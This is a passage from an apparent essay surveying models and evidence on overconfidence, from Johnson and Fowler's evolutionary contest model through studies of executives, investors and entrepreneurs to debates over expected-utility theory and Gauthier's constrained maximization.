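Against either rival, the overconfident bear earns 18.75 more than the unbiased one when the gap is below 10, and 12.5 less when it is between 10 and 20. With larger gaps, the two behave alike. Johnson and Fowler assume that small gaps are more common than large ones, so the overconfident bear earns more overall.

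### When the prize is worth the risk

Overconfidence spreads only if the prize is valuable enough compared with the cost of a fight. We can find the threshold by asking when a population of overconfident bears could be invaded by cautious ones. Take any contest with a gap below 2ε, which is 20 in the example. An overconfident bear always claims if it is the stronger one and claims half the time if it is the weaker one. Against its own kind, it therefore averages

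½(r − c/2) + ½(−c/2) = r/2 − c/2.

A bear that underrates itself by ε claims half the time if it is stronger and never if it is weaker, so it averages

½ × ½(r − c/2) = r/4 − c/8.

The first amount is larger when r/c is above 3/2. Johnson and Fowler prove that above this ratio no other degree of confidence can invade either, and the best bias equals the size of the error, ε.

If the value of the prize (r) divided by the cost of a fight (c) is between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, with the overconfident making up a share of (3r − c) / (r + 2c). This share is two thirds when r equals c. An unbiased population can also be stable in this range, but only if errors are small enough. If r/c is below 1/3, a population in which everyone is underconfident can be stable.

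Johnson and Fowler also simulated errors that follow a bell curve. Overconfidence wins when r/c is above about 0.7, and underconfidence wins below that. The threshold stays about the same with three contestants, and falls to about 0.45 if a fight harms the winner only a fifth as much as the loser. Greater uncertainty about rivals makes the winning bias larger, whether it is overconfidence or underconfidence. Unbiased judgement is stable at only one value of r/c.

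### Where the gain comes from

Johnson and Fowler give two reasons why overconfidence is advantageous. It keeps individuals from giving up prizes they would have won, and it leads them to claim prizes that a stronger but cautious rival leaves alone. In the contest with a gap of 5 and an unbiased rival, the overconfident bear earns 25 more than the underconfident one. Of this, 18.75 comes from claiming more often when it is the stronger bear, and 6.25 comes from claims it makes when it is the weaker one.

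The second source shrinks as overconfidence spreads. When errors have a fixed size, a stronger bear that is overconfident always claims the prize, so a weaker bear never finds it uncontested. When errors follow a bell curve, even an overconfident bear sometimes overrates its rival enough to stay away.

None of this depends on rivals knowing about the bias. They respond to their own estimate of a bear's strength and ignore the bear's estimate. The optimistic duopolist gained because its rival cut output, but the first overconfident bear faces rivals who behave as they did before. If every bear becomes overconfident, they fight in half of all contests with a gap below 20. Unbiased bears fight in a quarter of contests with a gap below 10 and in none with a gap of 10 or more.

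But a bias can beat a maximizer only if rivals react to it, so the unbiased bears must not be maximizing their payoffs. They claim only when they think they are stronger, no matter how valuable the prize is or how little they would lose by fighting. If fighting did almost no harm, a maximizer would always claim, but an unbiased bear would still walk away from any rival that looked stronger.

### Would a bolder rule do as well?

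A bear could judge its own strength correctly and claim the carcass unless its rival looked at least 10 stronger. It would behave like the overconfident bear in every contest, without believing anything false.

A maximizer might well adopt this rule. Suppose the other bears are overconfident and a rival looks 5 stronger, but is equally likely to be 5 weaker or 15 stronger. A weaker rival claims half the time, so claiming against it earns 75 on average. A stronger rival always claims, so claiming against it loses 50. Claiming therefore earns 12.5 on average. In general, claiming earns r/2 − 3c/4, which is positive when r/c is above 3/2, the same threshold as before. Johnson and Fowler's supplement discusses this equivalence but gives the payoff as r/4 − 3c/4, because it leaves out the chance that a rival who looks slightly stronger is in fact weaker and still fights.

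A maximizer could even do better than an overconfident bear by staying away from some rivals that look weaker. A rival that looks 9 units weaker is really either 19 units weaker or 1 unit stronger. If small gaps in strength are so common that such a rival is stronger more than 60 percent of the time, claiming loses on average, but the overconfident bear claims anyway.

Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, argue that a bias in belief can be optimal even though a bias in outcomes is not, and that theories of overconfidence need to explain the mechanisms behind decisions as well as their benefits. Castellano (2014), in *Bayes' rule and bias roles in the evolution of decision making*, attributes their disagreement with Johnson and Fowler to different starting assumptions. Johnson and Fowler start from a fixed rule and ask which bias makes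 it work best, while Marshall and colleagues want to derive the rule from what would be optimal.

Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, reply that a false belief may have evolved more easily than a better rule. A bias might use less energy, allow faster decisions or build on abilities that animals already had. The better rule might also be unable to evolve because every intermediate step towards it would lower fitness. They cite *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) for the related result that biased beliefs can help when something prevents people from updating their beliefs correctly.

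These replies are plausible, but they depend on some strategies being easier for brains to carry out than others, and the contest model doesn't include that difference. Johnson and colleagues' comparison with smoke alarms also fits the bolder rule at least as well as it fits overconfidence. Engineers make alarms very sensitive because a false alarm does less harm than an undetected fire. They do this by setting a low threshold, which doesn't require overestimating how often houses burn.

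Changing the stakes is one way to tell a false belief from a bold rule. If the carcass is worth 20 and the harm from a fight is still 50, overconfident bears lose 15 on average in each contest with a gap below 20. A bear that understood the stakes could stay away and lose nothing. Johnson and Fowler suggest that something similar has happened to people, whose overconfidence may have evolved when fighting did less harm relative to what they could win.

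However, the value of prizes in human prehistory is largely guesswork. *Overconfidence is universal?* points out that Johnson and Fowler's model yields underconfidence as readily as overconfidence, and that they only speculated that our ancestors faced a high enough ratio of benefit to cost. The study also found that overconfidence differed systematically across four populations and between tasks. Jefferson argues that some of the evidence on unrealistic optimism conflicts with explanations based on the costs of different errors.

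### Bluffing, war and reluctance to copy

Later simulations add features missing from the original model. In *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011), simulated states fight one another, and overconfident states come to outnumber unbiased and underconfident ones.

In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016), players can exaggerate their strength to themselves (overconfidence) and to others (bluffing). They compete with their neighbours in a network and copy the successful ones. Without punishment, both habits evolve to high levels, and bluffing reaches a higher level than overconfidence. This makes sense because a bluff can scare off a rival directly, while overconfidence only makes a player more willing to claim the resource. Both habits decline when a fight can expose players and punish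 them by resetting both habits to the lowest level in the population. Overconfidence nearly disappears when punishment is certain and players are quick to fight. The ratio of prize to cost hardly affects overconfidence in this model, although it was decisive in Johnson and Fowler's.

Overconfidence can also spread without raising anyone's payoff. In *Reciprocity-based cooperative phalanx maintained by overconfident players*, Szolnoki and Chen (2018) simulate people who copy neighbours who seem more successful than themselves. Those who overrate their own success see little reason to copy anyone, so they stay overconfident while others change, until everyone is overconfident. Selection isn't payoff-monotonic here, because how long a trait lasts depends partly on how its owner judges success.

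### When rivals can see the confidence

Gannon and Zhang (2020), in *An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence*, replace the fixed rule with players who weigh the stakes. Two players decide whether to fight for a prize. A fight gives the winner R and the loser r, and reduces each player's payoff by c. A player who fights unopposed gets R, and anyone who doesn't fight gets r. The players are equally able, so each has an even chance of winning a fight, but some believe their chances are better.

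With R = 6, r = 3 and c = 2, a player who is sure his opponent will fight expects to gain by fighting only if he thinks his chance of winning is above c / (R − r), or two thirds. A rational player knows his chance is one half, so he backs down if he can see that his opponent is overconfident enough to fight regardless. The opponent then earns 6 and he earns 3. But two such overconfident players fight each other and average 2.5 each.

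The share of overconfident players in the population depends on how rational players behave when they meet each other. If rational players avoid fights and take turns winning the prize, their payoff from these meetings averages 4.5, and the population settles at 75 percent overconfident. If they randomize instead, their payoff averages 3, and the overconfident share is about 86 percent. Gannon and Zhang show that the share is always above half when c lies between (R − r)/2 and R − r. Their result depends on commitment, much as in the case of the overconfident firm that kept a rival out of a market.

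Hidden overconfidence brings no such advantage. In equilibrium, about 86 percent of all choices are to fight, and fighting and not fighting both earn 3 on average. Rational players are therefore willing to do either, and they earn as much as overconfident ones. Gannon and Zhang say that at least two thirds of the population will still be overconfident, but this assumes that almost nobody has exactly correct beliefs. A population of only rational players who each fight about 86 percent of the time would also be in equilibrium. Hidden bias is an advantage in Johnson and Fowler's model because the unbiased individuals there ignore the stakes, whereas Gannon and Zhang's rational players take them into account.

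### Overconfidence in tournaments

Confidence can also make people try less hard. In *Less Risk, More Effort*, Jacober and Santos-Pinto study tournaments in which the person with the higher output wins a prize, as when two managers compete for promotion. Output depends on ability, effort and luck. An overconfident player overestimates his ability by a fixed amount, so he thinks he is ahead before he starts.

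An overconfident player works less than an equally able rational opponent and, if luck follows a bell curve, wins less than half the time. Suppose the prize is worth 30, each player's luck has a variance of 16, and effort has the exponential cost that Jacober and Santos-Pinto assume. A player who overrates his output by 4 then wins about 48.4 percent of the time. After the cost of effort, his average payoff is 12.84, slightly below the 12.88 he would earn if he were rational, while his opponent's rises to 13.36. She knows about his bias, but this doesn't help him, because she hardly reduces her own effort.

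The results change if players can also choose how much luck matters. Two rational players both choose high risk, because effort then has less influence on who wins, so they can work less. Two sufficiently overconfident players choose low risk to protect the leads they think they have. Effort then matters more, so they may work harder than rational players would. If they can choose between variances of 4 and 16 and both overrate themselves by 1, each averages about 11.0 after the cost of effort, compared with 12.9 for two rational players, and the organizer gets more work for the same prize.

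Jacober and Santos-Pinto don't model selection, but these payoffs don't suggest that selection would favour overconfidence. The outcome may differ if confidence makes effort seem more productive, as with the co-author who overrates what his effort will achieve. Jacober and Santos-Pinto cite work by Santos-Pinto and Sekeris in which moderately confident players work harder than their rivals, while players with low or very high confidence work less. Gannon and Zhang cite a 2011 paper by Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst that finds an advantage for overconfident players in contests where effort raises the chance of winning.

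### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, and he developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel in 2011. Someone who believes his own exaggeration doesn't have to hide anything, so he may be more convincing than a liar. As with commitment, the benefit depends on how others react. But a rival backs down from a committed opponent because he knows the opponent is overconfident, whereas an employer hires an overconfident applicant because she mistakes his confidence for ability.

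Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, tested the idea in two experiments with 688 subjects in total. Subjects first took an intelligence test. Some then learned that they could later earn money by persuading others in the role of employers that they had done well. The control group had no such opportunity. Before any persuasion, all subjects privately estimated their chance of being among the top two in a randomly chosen group.

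Schwardmann and van der Weele paid subjects so that honest estimates were the most profitable. Each subject named the probability of winning at which a lottery would be as attractive as a bet that they had scored in the top two. Overstating it would only have led to worse bets, so a higher number should reflect a real belief.

Subjects who expected to persuade someone were significantly more overconfident than the control group. In the working paper, *Deception and Self-Deception* (2016), the difference was 50 percent, and these subjects also responded less to objective feedback. To test whether confidence helped, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave subjects feedback that was partly random. Those whose confidence rose by chance were more persuasive in the face-to-face meetings that followed. Without this random variation, confident people might have been more persuasive for some other reason,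 such as being better speakers.

A newer experiment by Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same two effects and looked at how people deceive themselves. Subjects were more likely to overestimate their performance if they expected to have to persuade others. When they could gather information about how they had done, they searched in ways more likely to bring good news. The resulting confidence made them more persuasive.

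Neither experiment shows that self-deception evolved for this purpose. Imperfect Cognitions' *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's competing theory that people reason mainly to find arguments that will persuade others, and persuade themselves as a by-product. Subjects who prepared their case in advance might become overconfident under either theory.

Overconfidence may also bring status. Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012) reported six studies in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*. In one, about 240 business students marked which names, events and books on a list they recognized, without knowing that some were invented. Students who claimed to recognize more of the invented items later had higher status in their project teams. That correlation could have other causes, such as an outgoing personality, but the six studies also included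 experiments, and in one, increasing people's desire for status made them more overconfident.

It is less clear why others keep believing confident people. Dawson and de Meza object in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* that Trivers's account doesn't explain why people trust sincere messages when self-deception is so common. If enough less able applicants deceive themselves into seeming confident, an employer who understands this will ignore confidence, just as Ann would ignore an honest look that any cheat could put on.

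People may not correct for others' overconfidence even when they have evidence of it. In three studies published in 2013, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore let group members find out how well their overconfident colleagues had really done. The groups still viewed these colleagues positively.

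## Do overconfident executives, fund managers and entrepreneurs prosper?

An overconfident person can win a job because others admire them, whether or not they do it well. In the models, a disposition spreads if people who have it earn more. For a real executive, earning more could mean higher profit for the firm, higher pay, or a longer career, and these don't always go together. Evidence that a bias works as a commitment has to show not only success but also that competitors know about the bias and give way because of it. Higher sales are not enough, because an optimistic duopolist outsells a realist even when nobody recognizes its bias and the bias lowers its profit.

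Studying only surviving firms can also make overconfidence look more profitable than it is. Suppose 100 cautious executives each earn their firms 10, while 100 overconfident ones each take a gamble that has a one-in-ten chance of earning 80 and otherwise bankrupts the firm, leaving nothing. The overconfident group averages 8. But among the surviving firms, a researcher will typically find about ten overconfident executives earning 80 each and 100 cautious ones earning 10 each.

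In this section, "overconfidence" mostly means overestimating what one's own leadership or investments will achieve, but the survey of finance chiefs below measured overprecision, and the study of store managers measured overplacement.

### Who counts as overconfident?

Most research on chief executives infers their beliefs from when they use their stock options. An option lets an executive buy company shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant, for up to ten years. An executive's pay, savings and reputation already depend on one company, so a cautious one should use the options and sell the shares once the price has risen enough. An executive who keeps waiting may be overestimating how well the company will do under his leadership.

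An executive who holds on to his options might also know something the market doesn't. Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, checked this with data on 477 large American firms from 1980 to 1994. Executives who held on to options after the shares had risen by two thirds beat the S&P 500 only 46 percent of the time, so most of them probably had no special information.

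The most widely used version of the measure, called "Longholder", counts a chief executive as overconfident if he ever kept an option into its final year when the shares were at least 40 percent above the option's exercise price. An executive usually has to stay for years to meet this test, and his company's shares must have risen, so the definition might explain any finding that Longholders have longer careers or more successful companies.

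The measure is also noisy. Malmendier and Tate (2015), in *Behavioral CEOs*, applied it to two newer databases that should have given identical results, but the correlation between the results was only 0.56. The measure classified about 40 percent of chief executives as overconfident in the newer data and about 20 percent in the older sample, perhaps because companies had begun granting many more options. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared the measure with detailed personality assessments. Longholders had traits typical of overconfident people, but also traits typical of less able ones, so some of the harm that studies attribute to overconfidence may come from low ability.

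Other researchers count how often the business press calls executives "confident" or "optimistic" instead of "cautious" or "steady", or how often their earnings forecasts turn out too high. Some now use transcripts of executives' calls with investors, as in Cutter's *Overconfident CEOs Simplifying Firms Ignoring Risks*, which covers 2002 to 2023.

Surveys can measure beliefs directly. Malmendier and Tate describe a study by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), who asked American chief financial officers every quarter for ten years to forecast the stock market's return. The ranges they gave should have contained the actual return 80 percent of the time but did so only 36 percent of the time. If returns follow a bell curve and the ranges were centred correctly, they were little more than a third as wide as they should have been. The 36 percent figure is less certain than it would be with the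 same number of independent forecasts, because everyone surveyed in the same quarter was trying to predict the same return, and the period included two crashes.

This bias differs from the one inferred from the options. An option is worth more when the share price is likely to swing widely, so an executive who underestimated those swings would have less reason to keep the option.

### Spending the firm's money

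An overconfident chief executive may invest too much or too little, depending on where the money comes from. Suppose he overestimates the return on every new project by 20 percent. If a project costs 20 and will return 18, he expects 21.6. He goes ahead if the company has the cash, and shareholders lose 2.

Now suppose a project costs 20 and will return 22, but he has to sell new shares to pay for it. The company will be worth 122, so the new investors want 20/122 of it, or 16.4 percent. He thinks the company will be worth 176.4, so the existing shareholders would be left with 147.5. Since he believes they already own 150, he turns down a project that would have gained them 2.

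Investment at firms with overconfident chief executives should therefore depend more on available cash, and Malmendier and Tate found that it did. In the older sample, each extra dollar of cash flow went with roughly 13 to 24 cents more investment under an overconfident chief executive than under others, depending on the measure and the controls. The effect was strongest at firms that relied most on selling shares. When they repeated the test with data from 1996 to 2012, the difference was about 1 cent per dollar, which they call modest, and it appeared only among firms without an investment-grade credit rating.

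Acquisitions provide clearer evidence of losses. Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, studied 394 of the large firms in the older sample. Longholders bought at least one company in 16 percent of their years in charge, compared with 11 percent for other chief executives. In the three days around when a bid was announced, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90 percent under a Longholder and 0.12 percent under other chief executives. For a company worth $5 billion, those are losses of $45 million and $6 million.

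A share price should reflect everything investors expect from a deal, including any retreat by competitors. Investors could be wrong, but they evidently didn't expect rivals' reactions to make up for the cost of these acquisitions. Malmendier and Tate accept that overconfidence may help a firm in other ways, such as by making its threats credible, but they conclude that it doesn't help through mergers.

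Success may also cause overconfidence. Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance* describes a study by Matt Billett and Yiming Qian of acquisitions between 1980 and 2002. A chief executive's first acquisition hardly changed the company's value, while later ones tended to reduce it. Billett and Qian think that executives credit their own skill for early good luck. If so, overconfidence could look profitable in a comparison at a single moment just because recent success makes people more likely to be overconfident.

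Overconfident executives may also cut spending that would have paid off later. Nanyang Technological University's *Executive confidence and myopic marketing management* describes research in which moving from the lower to the upper quartile of confidence was associated with a rise of 0.29 percentage points in short-sighted marketing management, such as cutting the marketing budget to improve the current year's results. The researchers estimated that this reduced market value by $22 million over the next few years.

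### More patents

The results for innovation are more favourable. Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found that between 1993 and 2003, firms with overconfident chief executives chose riskier projects and spent more on innovation. They applied for more patents, and those patents received more citations, even after controlling for research spending. In an earlier version, Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2010) reported that the advantage existed only in innovative industries, and that these firms did not have lower sales, returns on assets or market value relative to their assets.

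These results are consistent with overconfident executives taking more risks. A shareholder with stakes in fifty companies wants each of them to take risks that are profitable on average, but a chief executive whose wealth depends on one company may avoid them. Overconfidence can offset that caution, whether or not competitors know the executive is overconfident, though a greater tolerance for risk would have the same effect. It is also unclear how much shareholders gained, since more patents don't necessarily mean higher profits, and finding no loss to shareholders doesn't show that they gained.

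Malmendier and Tate cite a 2011 study by Galasso and Simcoe that also found more innovation under overconfident chief executives, especially in competitive industries. Commitment could produce this pattern if competitors dropped out of research races they expected to lose. But competition might also push an overconfident executive to innovate more without changing his rivals' behavior. Only data on the rivals' research could distinguish between these explanations.

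### Does anyone give way?

A good test of commitment would track a firm's competitors after it appoints an overconfident chief executive. Where the firms' outputs are substitutes, competitors should cut production or investment, and cut more when the new executive is well known to be overconfident. None of the studies described above measured this.

*The Effect of CEO Overconfidence on Product Market Performance* comes closer by comparing firms with others in their industry in the same year. The more overconfident a chief executive was relative to his competitors, the faster his firm's sales grew relative to theirs. But a firm could outgrow its rivals whether or not they cut back, and faster growth might even reduce its profit.

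Evidence on prices is just as hard to interpret. *Behavioral Reasons for New Product Failure* found that overconfident decision makers were more likely to overestimate a new product's sales because they set its price too high. But a price that is too high can increase profit if competitors respond by raising theirs, so we can't tell from a missed sales forecast whether the firm lost money.

Hiring patterns provide some indirect evidence. Public utilities and telecommunications firms tend to choose less confident chief executives, according to a 2019 study cited in *CEO confidence bias and strategic choice*. This fits the theory, in which a monopolist gains nothing from a biased manager. But a regulated water company also has fewer risky projects that need a bold manager, so the pattern fits the other mechanism equally well.

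The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the oversight of American public companies. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2014) found that overconfident chief executives then invested less and took less risk, and that their firms performed better and gained market value. This result fits either harmful risk-taking or mutual commitment that had left everyone worse off. If the executives' boldness had been holding competitors back, restraining one firm alone might have hurt it, but the law restrained many competing firms at once. Two optimistic duopolists would also earn more if a law made both of them realistic.

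The best evidence that people respond to an executive's confidence comes from studying a firm's partners rather than its rivals. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Leaders?* (2016) finds that when a firm's chief executive is overconfident, its suppliers invest more in equipment or skills useful only for serving that firm, and stay with it longer. They seem to respond more to his willingness to tie his own wealth to the firm than to anything he says. This resembles the case of the enthusiastic co-author, whose partner works harder too. But suppliers might just be responding to larger orders, so the study supports the idea that an executive's overconfidence makes partners commit more, but doesn't prove it.

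Other people who notice the bias exploit it or protect themselves against it. Malmendier and Tate cite Otto (2014), who found that boards give smaller share grants and bonuses to chief executives who overestimate the future value of the company's shares. They also cite evidence from Sunder, Sunder and Tan (2010) that lenders take managers' biases into account when they set the conditions of a loan. An executive known to be overconfident can therefore be paid less, and his firm can face tighter loan conditions.

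### Getting the job and keeping it

*Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits (2023)* points out that many firms appoint overconfident chief executives even though research keeps finding that they do harm. One explanation is that boards choose them when they are likely to be useful. Malmendier and Tate describe work by Banerjee and others, which found that overconfident senior executives were more likely to become chief executive and tended to improve performance at mature firms that were changing strategy.

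Promotion may also favor managers who take risks that lower average profit. Suppose the most profitable of ten managers gets a promotion, with ties broken at random. Nine of them reliably earn 10. The tenth takes a gamble that earns 20 or loses 5 with equal probability, which averages 7.5. He gets the promotion half the time, while each of the others gets it one time in eighteen. If overconfidence leads people to take such gambles, it will be more common at the top than further down, even if it lowers profits and no competitor responds to it.

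Campbell and colleagues (2011), whose results Malmendier and Tate summarize, found that boards were more likely to force out chief executives with relatively low or high optimism than those with moderate optimism. This fits the idea that a moderate bias corrects for too much caution, but commitment also predicts that a moderate bias is best, as it was in the duopoly. The dismissals therefore suggest that extreme optimism is harmful, but they don't show why moderate optimism helps.

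*Behavioral Corporate Finance*, Guenzel and Malmendier's survey of research on executives' careers, concludes that selection, learning and market discipline are not enough to guarantee rational managers. Biased executives can survive, but survival alone doesn't show that the bias helped them.

### Investors and fund managers

Among small investors, the evidence mostly points to losses. Daniel and Hirshleifer (2016), in *Overconfident Investors, Predictable Returns, and Excessive Trading*, describe Barber and Odean's study of 78,000 clients of an American discount broker in the 1990s. Frequent traders earned about as much as infrequent traders before costs, but much less after costs. Only the least active fifth did at least as well as an index fund after costs. Buying and later selling a holding cost about 4 percent on average, so a household that replaced three quarters of its shares in a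 year would lose roughly 3 percent of its portfolio to costs.

A study by Grinblatt and Keloharju found that Finnish men whose psychological test results at 19 or 20 showed overconfidence later traded more often. The test measures overconfidence more directly than frequent trading does, since frequent trading isn't proof of overconfidence.

These losses don't contradict Hirshleifer and Luo's model, because the overconfident traders who prosper in it have real information and profit from noise traders who don't. If the broker's clients had known something useful, the most active ones should have earned more than the others before costs, but they didn't. The clients look more like the model's noise traders, and they were far too small for other traders to trade less in response to them.

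Professionals could be different, since they have better information, lower costs and sometimes enough money to move prices. Puetz and Ruenzi (2011), in *Overconfidence Among Professional Investors*, found that mutual fund managers traded more after their own funds had done well, but not after the whole market had. This suggests they took success as a sign of skill. Wang and colleagues, who ran the laboratory market with hidden signals, describe the wider evidence on overconfidence and trading profits as mixed. To test Kyle and Wang's idea that an overconfident fund manager makes rivals trade less, researchers would need to know what those rivals believed about the manager and how their orders changed.

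A fund manager can also prosper without beating the market. Daniel and Hirshleifer suggest that expensive funds survive because clients are overconfident about their ability to pick good managers. Since funds usually charge a percentage of the money they manage, a manager who attracts clients may earn a good living even if those clients would have done better in an index fund. Boldness is riskier for younger managers. *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1999) found that they were more likely than older managers to lose their jobs after performing poorly, and that they held more conventional portfolios.

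### Founders and inventors

People who start businesses are often very sure they will succeed. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed nearly 3,000 new business owners in the United States. About 81 percent put their own chance of success at 7 in 10 or better, but only 39 percent put the chances of other businesses like theirs that high. A third thought their own success was certain.

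Optimism may lead many entrepreneurs to start a business, but it doesn't seem to make them richer. In *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, de Meza, Dawson and colleagues (2019) used British surveys that followed the same people over many years. They measured how far people's financial expectations exceeded their later results while they were still employees, so success in business could not have caused the optimism. Among those who later started a business, people with above-average optimism earned about 30 percent less than those with below-average optimism. One likely reason is that optimists leave jobs for poor opportunities that realists would turn down.

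Persistence looks wise if we study only successful inventors, because we see a few large gains and miss the many losses. Åstebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, followed 1,091 inventions that a Canadian programme had assessed for their inventors. Only 75 reached the market, and about 60 percent of those lost money, but six earned returns of more than 1,400 percent.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports that 47 percent of inventors continued after the programme told them their project was hopeless, and that on average they doubled their losses before giving up. Of 411 projects with the lowest grade, five reached the market and none succeeded. These inventors had bad ideas and no competitors to scare off. Persistence might still benefit inventors who have better prospects or who can scare off a competitor by carrying on.

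### Why experience doesn't cure it

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) tested whether regular feedback corrects overconfidence. It studied about 230 managers who each ran a store for the same food and drink chain. Every quarter, the company ranked them on profit, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's review, and sent everyone the full table. A manager's rank affected their bonus, which was typically about 22 percent of salary.

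Huffman and colleagues asked the managers to predict which fifth of the next ranking they would be in. Forty-eight percent placed themselves higher than a forecast based on their past results did, and 21 percent placed themselves lower. Managers with more than two years of experience were just as overconfident.

Managers seem to be overconfident partly because they misremember past results. When asked to recall their place in a ranking they had received about two months before, the best performers were accurate, while the others made many mistakes, mostly in their own favour. Those who remembered a better result than they had achieved were also more likely to predict too good a result. Private information could not plausibly explain the predictions, but a model in which managers learned from distorted memories came much closer to explaining them.

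The overconfident managers did no better or worse overall in the next two quarters. Their stores tended to make higher profits but had lower customer service scores. They also hired fewer assistant managers than the company recommended, which would save on wages and might explain both results. They were slightly less likely to leave, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With so few managers, the study could have missed a modest advantage or disadvantage. Commitment probably explains little of this, since a manager competing with more than 200 others for rank has no reason to run his store differently in response to one rival's overconfidence.

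## Do these results refute expected-utility maximization or move it to another level?

The store managers kept their false beliefs for years without obvious harm to their results, and in some of the models people like them replace realists entirely. Whether this counts against expected-utility theory depends on what we expected competition to produce. Economists have used the selection argument to support three different claims: that surviving agents maximize their material payoff, that they maximize some consistent utility function, and that their beliefs are accurate.

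The models contradict the claim about material payoff when rivals know an agent's type and react to it. Most of them assume consistency, so they give little reason to doubt it. Even revengeful bargainers and spiteful duopolists are modelled as utility maximizers, and a model in which every type has a utility function can't show that utility maximizers lose to agents who aren't. Accurate beliefs are a harder case, because a false belief and an unusual preference can lead to the same behaviour.

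### A false belief that works like a wish

In the duopoly, firm 1's true profit is q₁(120 − q₁ − q₂). If the firm overestimates demand by τ, it tries to maximize

q₁(120 + τ − q₁ − q₂) = q₁(120 − q₁ − q₂) + τq₁.

The right-hand side is also the objective of a firm that has correct beliefs but values each unit it sells at τ on top of the profit. The two firms produce the same output against any rival and earn the same profit, so selection in this market can't favor one over the other.

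Heifetz and colleagues suggest that their result on optimism could explain why people cling to beliefs despite contrary evidence. They conclude that there is no reason to expect people to learn to update their beliefs correctly over time. But the same calculation applies to a population of perfect learners who differ only in how much they enjoy selling. The model favours firms that act boldly, and whether they do so because of mistaken beliefs or because they enjoy selling depends on which trait was present in the population to begin with.

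Suppose the strength of demand is equally likely to be 90 or 150, and firms choose their outputs before learning which. A mistaken firm puts the chance of strong demand at 3/4, so it expects 135 on average instead of 120. An ambitious firm knows that the odds are even but values each sale at an extra 15. Against a realist, either firm produces 50 and earns 1,750 on average, but their responses to other offers can tell them apart.

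Now someone offers each firm a bet that pays 100 if demand is strong and costs 200 if it is weak. The mistaken firm expects to gain 25 and accepts, although the bet loses 50 on average. The ambitious firm declines. Then a foreign customer, whose purchases don't affect the home market, offers to buy ten units at 5 below cost. The ambitious firm accepts, giving up 50 in profit for sales it values at 150. The mistaken firm cares only about profit and can see that the order loses money, so it declines.

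| | Realist | Mistaken firm | Ambitious firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit against a realist | 1,600 | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| Bet on strong demand | Declines | Accepts, loses 50 on average | Declines |
| Order at 5 below cost | Declines | Declines | Accepts, loses 50 |

If such bets come along more often than loss-making orders, ambitious firms outgrow mistaken ones. If they come along less often, mistaken firms grow faster. Selection therefore favours accurate beliefs here only if a firm loses more money when its boldness comes from error than when it comes from ambition. A firm with accurate beliefs and a taste for sales in this one market would do better than either, if such a specific taste could arise.

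### Losing for certain

The mistaken firm's bet loses money on average, but it wins half the time, so it isn't the kind of guaranteed loss that defenders of expected-utility theory usually appeal to.

A money pump exploits preferences that run in a circle. Suppose a collector prefers painting A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 for each swap he likes. Starting with A, he pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. He has his original painting back and is 3 poorer. A Dutch book exploits inconsistent probabilities in a similar way. If a firm puts the chance of strong demand at 3/4 and the chance of weak demand at 1/2, it will pay 75 for a ticket worth 100 if demand is strong and 50 for one worth 100 if demand is weak. It spends 125 and collects 100 whether demand is strong or weak.

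Nobody can do this to the mistaken firm, because its probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 add up to one. The ambitious firm is not a money pump either, even if customers keep sending it loss-making orders, because it gets something it wants each time. Both firms are coherent expected-utility maximizers, and both earn more in the duopoly than a realist does.

### Maximizing one level up

An owner who hires an optimistic manager compares the profits that different managers would bring and picks the best. This is ordinary maximization, carried out through the manager. One can read the evolutionary models the same way. The bias of 24 that survives in the duopoly is the best reply to itself in the types game, as if two owners had each chosen it. On this reading, the results move maximization from the choice of acts to the choice of dispositions rather than refuting it, although nobody makes that choice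 when selection alone determines which dispositions survive.

But a stubborn owner can also beat a maximizing one in the types game. Suppose rivals know that owner 1 insists on a manager who overestimates demand by 40. Owner 2 then does best to hire one with a bias of 20 instead of 24. The firms produce 60 and 40, so owner 1 earns 1,200 and owner 2 earns 800, whereas two maximizing owners would earn 1,152 each. Once owner 2 has hired, a maximizer in owner 1's place would switch to a manager with a bias of 25 and earn 1,250, so owner 1 gains from his stubbornness only because rivals know he won't switch.

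So maximizers at the higher level are vulnerable for the same reason as those at the lower level. They are safe from this kind of competitor only when rivals can't see how they choose or don't respond to it.

### Acting on a disposition that was worth acquiring

Philosophers have long argued about the case in which one person both acquires a disposition and later acts on it. The central text is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), whose main argument MacIntosh outlines in *Two Gauthiers?*. A "constrained maximizer" deals morally with people who are disposed to do the same, because having this disposition brings the most utility a person can practically attain. Gauthier infers that acting on the disposition is also rational, even when another act would bring more utility.

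Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, illustrates this with two farmers. The first farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's, and each would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he gains nothing by returning his neighbour's help after he receives it. If he judges each act by its consequences from that moment on, he won't return it. Because he is a poor liar, his neighbour can tell that he won't, and both harvest alone.

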